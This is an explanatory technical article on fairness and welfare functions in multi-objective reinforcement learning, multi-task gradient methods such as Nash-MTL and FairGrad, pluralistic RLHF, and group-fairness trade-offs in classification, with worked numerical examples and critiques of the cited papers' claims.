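| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.25 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Welfare Q-learning did worse than both mixtures with three objectives but better than both with four or five. RAVI had the highest score in every row, but it had the advantage of starting with a complete model of the environment, while Welfare Q-learning has to learn by trial and error. RAVI's approximation can also lower its score considerably. When maximising maximin welfare with two objectives, it scored 3.00 and the computed mixture scored 4.07, which could not happen if RAVI had found the true optimum.

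### Learning the weights for maximin welfare

Park and colleagues returned to the weighted sum in 2024, but let the algorithm learn the weights. They use the fact that, when policies can randomise,

the maximum over policies of the lowest Jₖ = the minimum over weights of the maximum over policies of (w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ)

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The right-hand side works like a game in which an opponent chooses the weights that minimise the agent's best possible weighted sum. The opponent puts more weight on objectives where the agent does badly, so the agent has to do better on them.

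However, the right weights alone don't determine a fair policy. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With the right weights, one half each, always choosing (3, 0) achieves the highest possible weighted sum, 1.5 per step, but gives the second objective nothing. The fair solution is to choose (3, 0) and (0, 3) equally often, which has the same weighted sum but gives each objective 1.5 on average.

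Park and colleagues solve this by adding a small bonus for randomness. With a bonus strength of 0.1 in this example, the agent chooses (3, 0) and (0, 3) 49.8 per cent of the time each and (1, 1) the rest of the time. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights. To decide how to adjust them, it makes about 20 slightly altered copies of the weights, estimates the value the agent could achieve with each, and fits a straight-line trend to the results.

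In one test, the agent explored a maze containing one item of one type and three of another. It collected an average of 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second, compared with 0.76 and 2.56 for an agent trained on the average reward and 0.64 and 0.60 for a maximin version of DQN. But the agent could collect all four items, so the objectives did not conflict. The test shows that the algorithm learns well, but gives little evidence of how it handles a trade-off.

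A simulated junction with heavier traffic from the north and south is a better test. Returns were negative because they measured waiting. The worst-off road's return was −1,455 with the new algorithm, −1,837 with maximin DQN and −2,397 with the agent trained on the average. The new algorithm gave the north and south roads a combined 73 per cent of the weight. When the researchers kept all the weights equal, the gap between the busy and quiet roads grew.

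Two other methods change what the system learns from. Michailidis and colleagues applied the Lorenz-based method to transport planning in Xi'an and Amsterdam. It trains a network to choose actions that lead to a requested list of returns, and keeps the episodes whose returns are best by Lorenz dominance as examples to learn from. Siddique and colleagues object that relying on specific target returns limits how well the network adapts to new preferences. *FairDICE* learns from recorded behaviour because experimenting can be too costly or dangerous. It penalises policies that stray too far from that behaviour, where its estimates would be unreliable.

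### Many fair policies from one network

In June 2026, Siddique and colleagues presented a way to train one network that can produce many fair policies. The network takes the Gini weights as an input and is trained on randomly chosen weights, so a user can pick the weights after training. The basic version, F-MDQ, chooses actions by the Gini welfare of future rewards. FN-MDQ also counts the rewards collected so far, and FNS-MDQ adds randomisation. Because Gini weights apply to ranks, a user can choose how much priority to give whichever objective is worst off, but can't specify that one particular objective matters more than another, such as gold over stones.

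The paper claims that for any Gini weights, some policy in the "convex coverage set" is at least as fair as every other policy. This set contains the policies that are optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives. If the claim were always true, a designer could collect these policies first and then look for a fair one among them.

The taxi with three routes is a counterexample if the taxi can't randomise. With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the returns (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) score 0.6, 1 and 0.4. One ride in each district is therefore the fairest route, but no weighted sum selects it. A designer who searched only the weighted-sum optima could score at most 0.6.

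The proof fails by looking at each ordering of the Gini weights separately, because the best route under one ordering can score low under another. Gini welfare is the lowest weighted sum over all the orderings. With a weight of 0.8 on the home district, (3, 0) scores 2.4, the most of any route. With a weight of 0.2 it scores 0.6, so its Gini welfare is only 0.6.

The claim does hold if the taxi can randomise and the goal is the welfare of average returns. Mixing the other two routes 40/60 then gives average returns of (1.2, 1.2) and a Gini welfare of 1.2, the highest possible. This mixture is also optimal for a weighted sum with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. In general, randomising makes the set of possible average returns convex, and every Pareto-optimal point of a convex set is optimal for some weighted sum.

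Even then, the designer has to include ties. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, (3, 0) and (0, 2) also score 1.2, so an agent that maximises this weighted sum might choose either. Park and colleagues ran into the same problem. If the goal is average welfare, the claim fails even with randomisation, because the 40/60 mixture has an average Gini welfare of only 0.48, compared with 1 for a ride in each district. Siddique and colleagues partly acknowledge the difficulty by listing as a limitation that weighted sums may miss some Pareto-optimal policies.

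Their experiments don't depend on the claim, since the networks choose actions by Gini welfare. In the species, gathering and advertising tests, the new methods had higher Gini scores than three existing methods that learn sets of policies, and usually more balanced results. The experiments also measured hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies covers more good trade-offs. On this measure, FNS-MDQ beat the best existing method by 39 per cent in the gathering test, but only by about 3 per cent for species and 1 per cent for advertising. With five runs per method, the last two differences are too small to mean much.

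The higher Gini scores are also unsurprising, because the new methods were the only ones in the comparison trained on Gini welfare. In most tests in this field, researchers likewise train an agent to maximise a welfare function, then compare it with other agents on that function. This can show that the training worked, but not that the result is fair by any other standard or that the people affected would accept it. Nearly all the tests are also simulations, in which the agent sees every objective's score without error. A real delivery company would have to find out how well it was serving each customer, and customers might change their orders in response. The plans for Xi'an and Amsterdam concern real cities, but they were also evaluated on a computer.

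### Adjusting a trained policy at run time

All these methods build fairness into training. In August 2026, Siddique and colleagues tried to make an existing policy fairer without retraining it, which would be useful if one policy served many clients or the rules changed after deployment. They leave the original policy as it is and train a small additional network, QFair, on recordings of that policy with some random actions mixed in. Given the current state and the rewards collected so far, QFair estimates how much each action would add to final welfare. The system then changes the probability of each action a:

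new probability of a ∝ original probability of a × exp(λ × F(a))

F(a) is QFair's score, rescaled to be comparable across actions, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. At λ = 0 the policy doesn't change. The system must observe each objective's reward separately while running, even though the original policy was trained only on the total.

In the species test, the adjusted policies had the most balanced populations and the highest minimum population. Their Gini welfare was often similar to that of agents trained to maximise it from the start, and sometimes higher. The results of the crop test were less encouraging. The table shows the average rewards for PPO over five runs.

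| Policy | All four crops | Best crop | Worst crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on total reward | 700 | 700 | 0.01 |
| The same policy, adjusted at run time | 804 | 724 | 0.03 |
| Trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 203 | 52 |

The adjustment increased the total by 15 per cent and reduced the paper's measure of inequality from 1.00 to 0.88, but the worst crop still yielded almost nothing. Training on Gini welfare increased that crop's reward to 52 but reduced the total by 31 per cent. This relative loss is about twenty times the one in Weng's junction test, so how much total reward is lost to fairness depends on the environment.

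The adjustment may have had so little effect on the worst crop partly because the formula multiplies the original probabilities, so actions that the original policy almost never takes tend to remain rare. With two actions, if the original policy chooses the fairer one 0.1 per cent of the time, an adjustment with λ = 1 raises this only to about 0.7 per cent. QFair also assumes that the agent will mostly follow the original policy afterwards. It therefore assigns almost no value to a step towards a neglected crop if the agent would turn back under that policy before harvesting it.

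Training on Gini welfare was also unreliable. With A2C, the worst crop yielded 0.00 and almost all of the reward came from a single crop, as with training on the total. With DQN, the worst crop yielded 0.05 after Gini training, compared with 0.09 after standard training and 0.22 after the run-time adjustment.

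## Balancing training goals in neural networks and language models

The delivery agent balances rewards that it collects while acting. Developers face a similar problem when they train one neural network to do several tasks, because a training step that improves performance on one task can worsen it on another. The network in a self-driving car, for example, may have to find lanes and recognise other vehicles in the same images. Each task is an objective. Its score is a loss, which measures how badly the network does the task, so developers train the network to lower it.

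### When gradients conflict

Training changes the network's parameters in many small steps. For each task i, let gᵢ be the direction that lowers the task's loss fastest, with a length equal to the rate at which the loss falls in that direction. We call gᵢ the gradient, though strictly it is the negative of the gradient. A small step d lowers task i's loss by about gᵢ · d, the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). If the dot product is negative, the loss rises.

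The gradients g₁ and g₂ of two tasks' losses conflict when g₁ · g₂ is negative, because a small step that follows one gradient to lower its loss then raises the other loss. Suppose g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−6, 8). Gradient descent on the sum of the losses moves the network's parameters along −(g₁ + g₂) = (5, −8). This lowers the second loss quickly but raises the first, because g₁ · (5, −8) = 5 is positive. The second task dominates because its gradient is ten times as long, and this difference may be due only to the choice of unit. Recording an absolute error in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies both the loss and its gradient by 10.

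### Nash-MTL and FairGrad

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat every training step as a bargain between the tasks. Each task's gain is its rate of improvement, gᵢ · d, and the disagreement point is to leave the parameters as they are. Their method, Nash-MTL (for multi-task learning), looks for the step of limited length that maximises

log(g₁ · d) + … + log(gₙ · d)

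The solution follows in four steps:

1. A longer step in the same direction raises every logarithm, so the best step uses the full length allowed.
2. The sum of logarithms grows fastest in the direction g₁/(g₁ · d) + … + gₙ/(gₙ · d). At the best step this direction must be the same as d, since otherwise turning d slightly towards it would raise the sum.
3. Only the direction of d matters, so we can rescale d to make the two equal. Then d = w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ, where wᵢ = 1/(gᵢ · d).
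4. Substituting this d into the formula for the weights gives one equation per task, wᵢ × (w₁ gᵢ · g₁ + … + wₙ gᵢ · gₙ) = 1, which a computer can solve approximately at every step.

The third step assumes that no gradient is a combination of the others, which makes each task's weight one divided by its rate of improvement. Tasks that the others hold back therefore get more weight. With two tasks, the step always bisects the angle between the gradients. In the example, it points along (1, 2) and lowers the first loss at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of 10.

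Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, replace the logarithms with alpha-fairness. Their method, FairGrad, maximises the sum of (gᵢ · d)^(1−α)/(1 − α), and the same reasoning gives the weights

wᵢ = (gᵢ · d)^(−α)

At α = 0 every weight is 1, which gives the plain sum. At α = 1 the weights match those of Nash-MTL. As α goes to infinity, the slowest-improving task counts for more, and FairGrad approaches the older multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which maximises the smallest rate of improvement.

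Two perpendicular gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 10), show the difference clearly. The table gives the best step of length 1 for each method.

| Method | α | Step | Improvement on task 1 | Improvement on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | (0.10, 0.995) | 0.10 | 9.95 |
| Nash-MTL | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 7.07 |
| FairGrad | 2 | (0.91, 0.42) | 0.91 | 4.21 |
| MGDA | ∞ | (0.995, 0.10) | 0.995 | 0.995 |

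The plain sum moves almost entirely along the second gradient. Nash-MTL moves equally along both, although the second loss still falls ten times as fast in its own unit. MGDA moves almost entirely along the first gradient, because only that direction makes the two losses fall at the same rate. If the gradients differ in length only because of the units, these equal rates are meaningless, and MGDA has given nearly the whole step to one task because of the choice of units.

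Navon and colleagues consider most of Nash's axioms natural for tasks. They adopt the remaining one, that units don't matter, because it stops a single large gradient from dominating. Chen and Hooker object that this axiom rules out comparing people's gains, but their objection is weaker here because a task doesn't benefit when the network gets better at it.

However, balancing each step doesn't guarantee balanced results. Nash-MTL moves the disagreement point to the current parameters at every step, so it doesn't favor tasks the network does badly over those it already does well. MGDA can also stall when one task cannot improve any further. The smallest rate of improvement is then at most zero for any step, so MGDA's objective, like maximin welfare, doesn't increase when only the other tasks improve.

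Ban and Ji compared the methods on two standard datasets. In QM9, a network predicts 11 molecular properties with very different scales. In CelebA, it predicts 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces in photographs, such as whether the person is smiling. The table shows how much worse the shared network did, on average, than separate networks, each trained for one task.

| Method | QM9 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
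| Plain sum | 177.6% | 4.15% |
| Random weights | 203.8% | 1.46% |
| MGDA | 120.5% | 14.85% |
| Nash-MTL | 62.0% | 2.84% |
| FairGrad | 57.9% | 0.37% |

Balancing the tasks helped greatly on QM9, but a simpler method that is also unaffected by units already reduced the figure to 77.8 per cent, so much of the benefit probably comes from removing the effect of scale. On CelebA, whose tasks are all of the same kind, random weights did better than Nash-MTL. These figures are good evidence that FairGrad trains networks well, but because they are averages over tasks, they don't show how the worst-off task fared.

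### Qualities of an answer as objectives

Developers of language models also train for several goals at once, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These goals can conflict, since refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied reward models, which learn to predict how people would judge an answer. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained on only one. Neurons that promoted one quality often suppressed the other.

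*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) adapts MGDA to this problem. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Each quality has its own set of pairs, and therefore its own loss Lᵢ and gradient gᵢ.

Their method relies on another way of computing MGDA's step, which is to find the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can produce. Short gradients get the most weight, so ordinary MGDA can favour a quality that the model has almost finished learning. MGDA-Decoupled instead chooses the weights cᵢ that minimise the length of

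c₁g₁/L₁ + … + cₙgₙ/Lₙ

and then takes the step c₁g₁ + … + cₙgₙ, using the original gradients. Dividing by the loss shortens the gradients of qualities that still have far to go, which gives them more weight. If two perpendicular gradients have the same length and the losses are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

In a test problem with two objectives that share an optimum, MGDA-Decoupled came close to the optimum in 265 steps and equal weights took 1,201, while ordinary MGDA stalled. Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe the method as finding a direction that improves every objective, but it applies its weights to the original gradients, which breaks that guarantee. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1.2, 1.6) and the losses are 1 and 2. Dividing each gradient by its loss gives both a length of 1, so both weights are one half. Applying these weights to the original gradients gives a step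 of (−0.1, 0.8), which makes the first objective worse.

The researchers trained two small language models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on a dataset that rates answers for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with the highest-rated answers in the dataset. The next table shows each method's lowest score across the four qualities, where a score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

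| Training method | Gemma, worst quality | Qwen, worst quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7 | −61.4 |
| One combined rating | 4.7 | −58.8 |
| Equal weights | 5.2 | −57.4 |
| More weight on high losses (GroupDRO) | 5.3 | −57.7 |
| MGDA with all gradients scaled to length 1 | 4.7 | −56.8 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 5.6 | −57.1 |

MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on the lowest-scoring quality by tiny margins, 0.4 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Qwen. The researchers tested statistical significance only against the starting models. The qualities are also difficult to compare, because 47 per cent of the honesty comparisons were ties, which limits how far that score can rise. Honesty was Gemma's lowest-scoring quality under MGDA-Decoupled. The dataset doesn't rate harmlessness, so the experiment did not test the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that partly motivated it. Vári-Kakas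 and colleagues expect larger benefits where the goals conflict more.

Balancing methods may also treat too much of the conflict between objectives as unavoidable. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that these methods only choose a compromise on a fixed frontier, and that the prompt itself limits which combinations of qualities an answer can achieve. Its method raised individual qualities by 5 to 12.4 per cent after training on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. If conflicts are partly avoidable, a developer should look for ways to reduce them before deciding how to distribute the losses.

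### Can a quality be treated unfairly?

Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe their method in terms of fairness. They argue that fixed weights can cause "procedural unfairness" by favouring goals that are easier to learn, more common in the data or closer to what the model already does.

The best argument for using the word "fairness" here is that qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness often reflect what particular people care about. If most people who rate answers care about helpfulness and a minority cares about harmlessness, neglecting harmlessness neglects that minority. Harmlessness can also protect people outside the conversation, who don't get to rate answers. And a procedure can be unfair even if the qualities themselves have no claim to fair treatment. If a developer promises to weigh everyone's concerns on their merits, but training weighs them by how easy they are to learn,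 the people whose concerns get less weight as a result have a reason to complain.

Objectives such as honesty and comfort have no claim to fair treatment, so a developer who puts harmlessness first is not being unfair to helpfulness. Balancing objectives more evenly can even leave people worse off, for example if it makes a model more helpful with requests that endanger others.

The case against the word "unfair" is stronger for the experiment above. Its four sets of ratings cover the same answers, so none represents a separate group of people, and "neglect" would adequately describe a low weight on honesty. "Unfair" fits when a critic can say who loses and why that person had a claim to better treatment.

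Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "fairness" even more loosely in *GTALIGN*. They train a model to maximise the geometric mean of the user's welfare and the model's own, and say this "enforces fairness" because the mean is zero if either party's welfare is zero. But 40 per cent of the model's "welfare" is a score for following a prescribed reasoning format and producing a good payoff table, and the rest measures the quality and length of its answers. These are design goals, so balancing them with the user's interests doesn't protect a second party.

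If the qualities being balanced are not themselves owed fair treatment, their weights can reasonably follow the wishes of whoever the model serves. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) takes this approach. Its method also handles conflicting gradients, but it aims for a compromise that respects weights set by the user instead of treating all goals equally.

### People's preferences as objectives

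Calling a balance between objectives "fair" is easier to justify when each objective represents the preferences of a person or group. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted rewards. When developers use a single reward model, they treat disagreements as though everyone had the same underlying preferences.

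*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed how a single reward model can fail a minority. The model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group provides. Its minimum error for a group grows as that group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks. In one test, a single reward model predicted the choices of two equally represented groups with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

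MaxMin-RLHF sorts people into groups without knowing their identities. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. It then trains the language model to maximise maximin welfare by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and improving the answers for that group. In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

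A larger test used three pairs of groups. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and also judged the answers. The table shows how often the trained models beat the original model, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training method | First group (majority when unequal) | Second group (minority when unequal) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55% | 53% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55% | 45% |

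MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal groups, so the second row is the more relevant comparison. On a test of 50 prompts, its advantage there is only 2 points for the first group and 4 for the second. Both groups did better, so these preferences could be satisfied together, and the test provides little evidence about harder trade-offs.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later found that MaxMin-RLHF needs too much data and produces poor results for both groups when feedback from the minority is scarce, which is when the minority most needs protection. It proposes learning traits the groups share, so that feedback from the majority also helps to estimate what the minority wants.

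### Choosing between Nash, utilitarian and maximin aggregation

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) separates learning each party's preferences from choosing how to combine them. In its example, half the population values three answers A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly for every pair, so a single reward model cannot identify B as the compromise. Utilitarian welfare cannot either, because all three answers average 0.5, but Nash and maximin welfare both select B.

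One method learns a separate reward for each party and assumes that all the rewards depend on a small number of shared features. It then evaluates each policy using the least favourable rewards that are plausible given the data, and picks the policy with the highest welfare. This prevents it from choosing a policy only because the data contain little information about its drawbacks.

Zhong and colleagues prove the same error bound for all three welfare functions. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each party, so halving it takes four times as much data. They conclude that the choice of welfare function is mainly a social one and has little effect on how hard the rewards are to learn. However, equal upper bounds don't prove that the actual errors are equal.

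The proof also depends on a constant that the data cannot determine. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all of a party's rewards would not change its choices. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every reward to keep the parties' values above zero, and acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies. Suppose B is worth 0.4 to each party instead of 0.5. With no constant, the products are 0 for A, 0.16 for B and 0 for C, so Nash welfare selects B. With a constant of 1, the products are 2, 1.96 and 2, so B ranks last.

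Adding the same constant to every party's rewards does not change the maximin choice, but comparisons cannot show that the constants should be the same. Suppose A, B and C are worth (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) to two parties, so that B is the maximin choice. Adding 1 to the first party's rewards alone changes these values to (2, 0), (1.4, 0.4) and (1, 1), which makes C the maximin choice. A developer who trains on comparisons therefore has to choose a zero point for each party's rewards as well as a welfare function.

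### Turning limits on harm into training weights

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* how a developer can set a limit on harm and translate it into a training rule. They assume that each person's preferences are a list of weights θₙ on features of an answer. A model's impact, ψ, is the average amount it shifts those features compared with choosing answers at random. Person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, so a welfare of zero means that the person does as well as they would if answers were chosen at random.

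The possible impacts form a convex set, and welfare is linear in ψ. Finding the highest total welfare subject to a minimum for each person is therefore a standard optimisation problem. If wₙ is the person's original weight, the solution also maximises

(w₁ + η₁) θ₁ · ψ + … + (w_N + η_N) θ_N · ψ

The extra weight ηₙ is never negative, and is zero for anyone who ends up above their minimum. Limiting harm therefore means giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. The same formula works for groups, with the group's combined preferences in place of an individual's.

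Suppose Ada and Ben use the same assistant. Ada wants blunt answers and Ben wants gentle ones, but both want sources. Let x be the share of blunt answers minus the share of gentle ones. If the assistant always gives sources, Ada's welfare is 3x + 1 and Ben's is −2x + 1.

| Minimum for each user | Blunt answers | Ada's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 | −1 | 3 |
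| 0 (no worse than random) | 75% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 (highest possible) | 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is the maximin solution, which Wojtowicz and colleagues derive as a special case. Giving Ben 1.5 times Ada's weight can meet both limits. But the weighted total is then 2.5 for any share of blunt answers, because 3x and 1.5 × 2x cancel out. Training on the weights alone could therefore produce any of the three rows. Park and colleagues broke similar ties with a bonus for randomness. The developer has to keep checking the limit itself or aim directly for the chosen impact.

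Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to the estimated preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. When they maximised total welfare or imitated ordinary RLHF, some people were worse off than under random choices. With limits on harm, nobody fell below the chosen minimum, but average welfare dropped as the minimum rose. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people.

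These results are calculated from fitted preferences, so they don't show how people would judge a newly trained model. The researchers note that the guarantee depends on the quality of the features. If someone cares about a quality that the features omit, the model could harm that person without the calculation showing it. The limits apply to averages over many questions, so a person may still dislike many individual answers. The researchers leave open who should choose the minimum.

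### How language models allocate resources themselves

Language models may also make allocation decisions without anyone giving them a welfare function. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested which criterion the models follow. In each of 63 simulations, a large language model handed out 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. The questions tested mathematics and fact-finding. If a recipient failed, the large model could give the question to another.

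The researchers treated each question as a job opportunity. They measured fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient received, so 1 means perfectly equal shares. They measured efficiency as the number of correct answers divided by the cost, which depended on the length of the answers. They multiplied fairness by efficiency to get the overall score. The table shows four of the 20 models and three simple rules.

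| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 (fairest model) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Always the recipient with fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
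| One of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian, because they accept severe inequality for the sake of productivity. Every model did distribute the questions less equally than random choice. But the models were not very productive either, since the best reached only 57 per cent of the efficiency of the simple rule in the last row. Using that rule in 38 per cent of the simulations and the equal-shares rule in the rest would average about 0.69 for fairness and 70.6 for efficiency, better than any of the 20 models on both measures.

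Another explanation is that the models misjudged the recipients. Each allocator saw a rating of every recipient's general ability at the start, but results from only the three most recent rounds. Shi and colleagues found that some models that rank highly as chatbots, including GPT-5, relied too much on the initial ratings and too little on actual performance. An allocator that favours the wrong recipients produces inequality without much efficiency, whatever its criterion.

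"Utilitarian" also has an unusual meaning here. Under the benchmark's assumption that a recipient's welfare is the number of questions it receives, total welfare barely depends on who receives them. Efficiency measures what the group produces, which benefits whoever needs the answers. The benchmark therefore shows how models trade off output against equal shares, but not whether they would maximise the recipients' total welfare.

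The models' behaviour shifted easily. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3's explanations to a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. They also added four kinds of persuasion to the instructions of ten models. Threatening penalties for inequality raised average fairness by 0.08 and lowered efficiency by 6.26. Promising rewards for equality had a similar effect, while appeals to evidence or values raised fairness by only 0.02 or 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the threat. Its fairness rose by 0.23 and its efficiency fell by 17.92.

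Studies from 2026 found a preference for equality instead. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* tested 11 models on medical dilemmas in which principles such as justice and patient benefit conflicted. All of them chose justice most often, usually interpreting it as distributing resources equally and less often as giving more to those in greater need. *Fair Like Us?*, by Han, Hosseini and colleagues, found that language models tend to prefer stricter fairness constraints than people do, although the models also acted more in their own interest and were sensitive to how the researchers presented the information.

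The difference may come from the newer models or from the tasks. A single explicit dilemma can make it clear that fairness is at stake, whereas in the 2025 benchmark inequality built up over many small decisions. A model's answers to ethical questions are therefore weak evidence of how it would distribute work over a hundred rounds.

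## Equal rates between groups compared with maximum welfare

Suppose a bank can accept 50 per cent of the applicants in one group and 40 per cent in another, or 30 per cent in each. Demographic parity favours the second policy because its gap is zero, although both groups get fewer loans. Chen and Hooker make the contrast exact by writing demographic parity as if it were a welfare function:

W = 1 − |first group's selection rate − second group's selection rate|

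The table compares it with three ordinary welfare functions, using each group's selection rate as its score.

| Criterion | Rates of 0.5 and 0.4 | Rates of 0.3 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (1 minus the gap) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Utilitarian (average) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Nash | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Maximin | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The parity function lacks efficiency, the property that more is better. Raising the first group's rate from 0.3 to 0.5 while the second group's stays at 0.3 lowers the function's value from 1 to 0.8, even though neither group is worse off.

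However, developers rarely minimise the gap alone. They usually maximise accuracy or profit and use parity to limit the gap. Suppose a bank can set a separate cut-off for each group, and its profit peaks at an acceptance rate of 0.5 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. It would have no reason to choose 0.3 for both, because at any common rate below 0.4, accepting more people from both groups would raise profit. The most profitable common rate lies between 0.4 and 0.5, so the first group loses some loans and the second gains some. Both groups are more likely to lose if the bank has to apply one rule to everybody, because a change that narrows the gap can turn away people in both.

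### How a stricter limit can hurt both groups

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied a support vector machine, which draws one boundary through the data and accepts everyone on one side. Training minimises a measure of prediction error while keeping a measure of the gap between groups below a limit, ε, so a smaller ε means stricter parity. Hu and Chen count acceptance as a benefit and define a group's welfare as the share of its members that the classifier accepts.

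As the fairness limit ε shrinks, the classifier's decision boundary moves. At first it may not cross anybody, so every decision stays the same even though the classifier meets a stricter standard and has a higher training loss. Eventually the boundary crosses someone and changes their decision. Hu and Chen identify the steps at which that person goes from accepted to rejected, either because the earlier acceptance was a mistake or because the new rejection is. That person's group has one fewer acceptance, the other group has gained nothing, and the training loss is higher. A single step normally changes one person's decision, so both groups lose only over a series of steps. Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the stricter limit violates the Pareto principle, under which a planner should not rank one option above another that everybody finds at least as good.

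They tested this on the Adult dataset, the income data that Cousins later used, with women and men as the groups. The limit had no effect once ε reached about 0.175. Below that, neither group's welfare rose or fell steadily as the limit tightened. Some stricter limits left at least one group worse off than a looser limit did, and neither group better off.

One weakness of the experiment is that it limited a proxy that is easier to compute than the gap in acceptance rates, the covariance between people's group and their distance from the decision boundary. If the only person to lose an acceptance belongs to the group with the lower rate, the gap widens while the proxy shrinks. Some of the harm may therefore come from the proxy rather than from parity. Hu and Chen argue that the problem is more general, since other constraints with a similar mathematical form also change decisions in jumps.

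*Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) shows similar behaviour in pricing. It examines companies that estimate how customers in different groups respond to prices, then set prices from those estimates. Two different estimates can meet the same fairness requirement, but as the requirement becomes stricter, consumer surplus (what customers gain from buying below the most they would pay) and social welfare rise under one estimate and fall under the other. In another case, profit, consumer surplus and social welfare all fall until the requirement reaches a certain level of strictness. A company's parity score alone would not show which of these had happened.

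### The welfare weights behind a decision

Hu and Chen also suggest a way to examine who a decision rule favours. Suppose a planner divides a resource to maximise a weighted sum of people's well-being, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ. At the best division, a little more of the resource must add the same weighted amount whoever receives it, since otherwise the planner would move some of it. If mᵢ is how much person i would gain from a little more, then

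wᵢ × mᵢ = k for everyone, so wᵢ = k / mᵢ

An observer can also infer the welfare weights from a decision. Suppose a lender divides credit between two people, and at the chosen division another unit would add 4 to the poorer person's well-being and 1 to the richer person's. The implied weights are 0.2 for the poorer person and 0.8 for the richer, so the lender is acting as if the richer person's well-being counted four times as much. This criticism is more informative than a difference in rates, but it requires an estimate of what each person would gain.

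Hu and Chen extend the method to yes-or-no decisions, where it is weaker. If each person's weight is k divided by their gain from acceptance, then accepting anyone adds k to total weighted welfare. A planner with these weights would consider all selections of the same size equally good, so the weights do not explain why one was chosen. A yes-or-no decision can reveal at most a range of possible weights. For example, a planner maximizing weighted welfare would accept someone who gains 1 over someone who gains 4 only if the first person's weight is at least four times the second's.

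A planner who starts from the weights may find that the classifier cannot make the decisions that maximise welfare. Hu and Chen give an algorithm that lists every set of decisions a linear boundary can produce. For n people and d features, it takes on the order of nᵈ × d steps. With 1,000 people, that is about 3 billion steps for three features and 10³¹ for ten.

### The levelling-down objection

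Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for a change that achieves equality by making the better-off worse off while helping nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many methods for enforcing group fairness do this, and that researchers often fail to notice because they measure only the gap between groups and overall accuracy.

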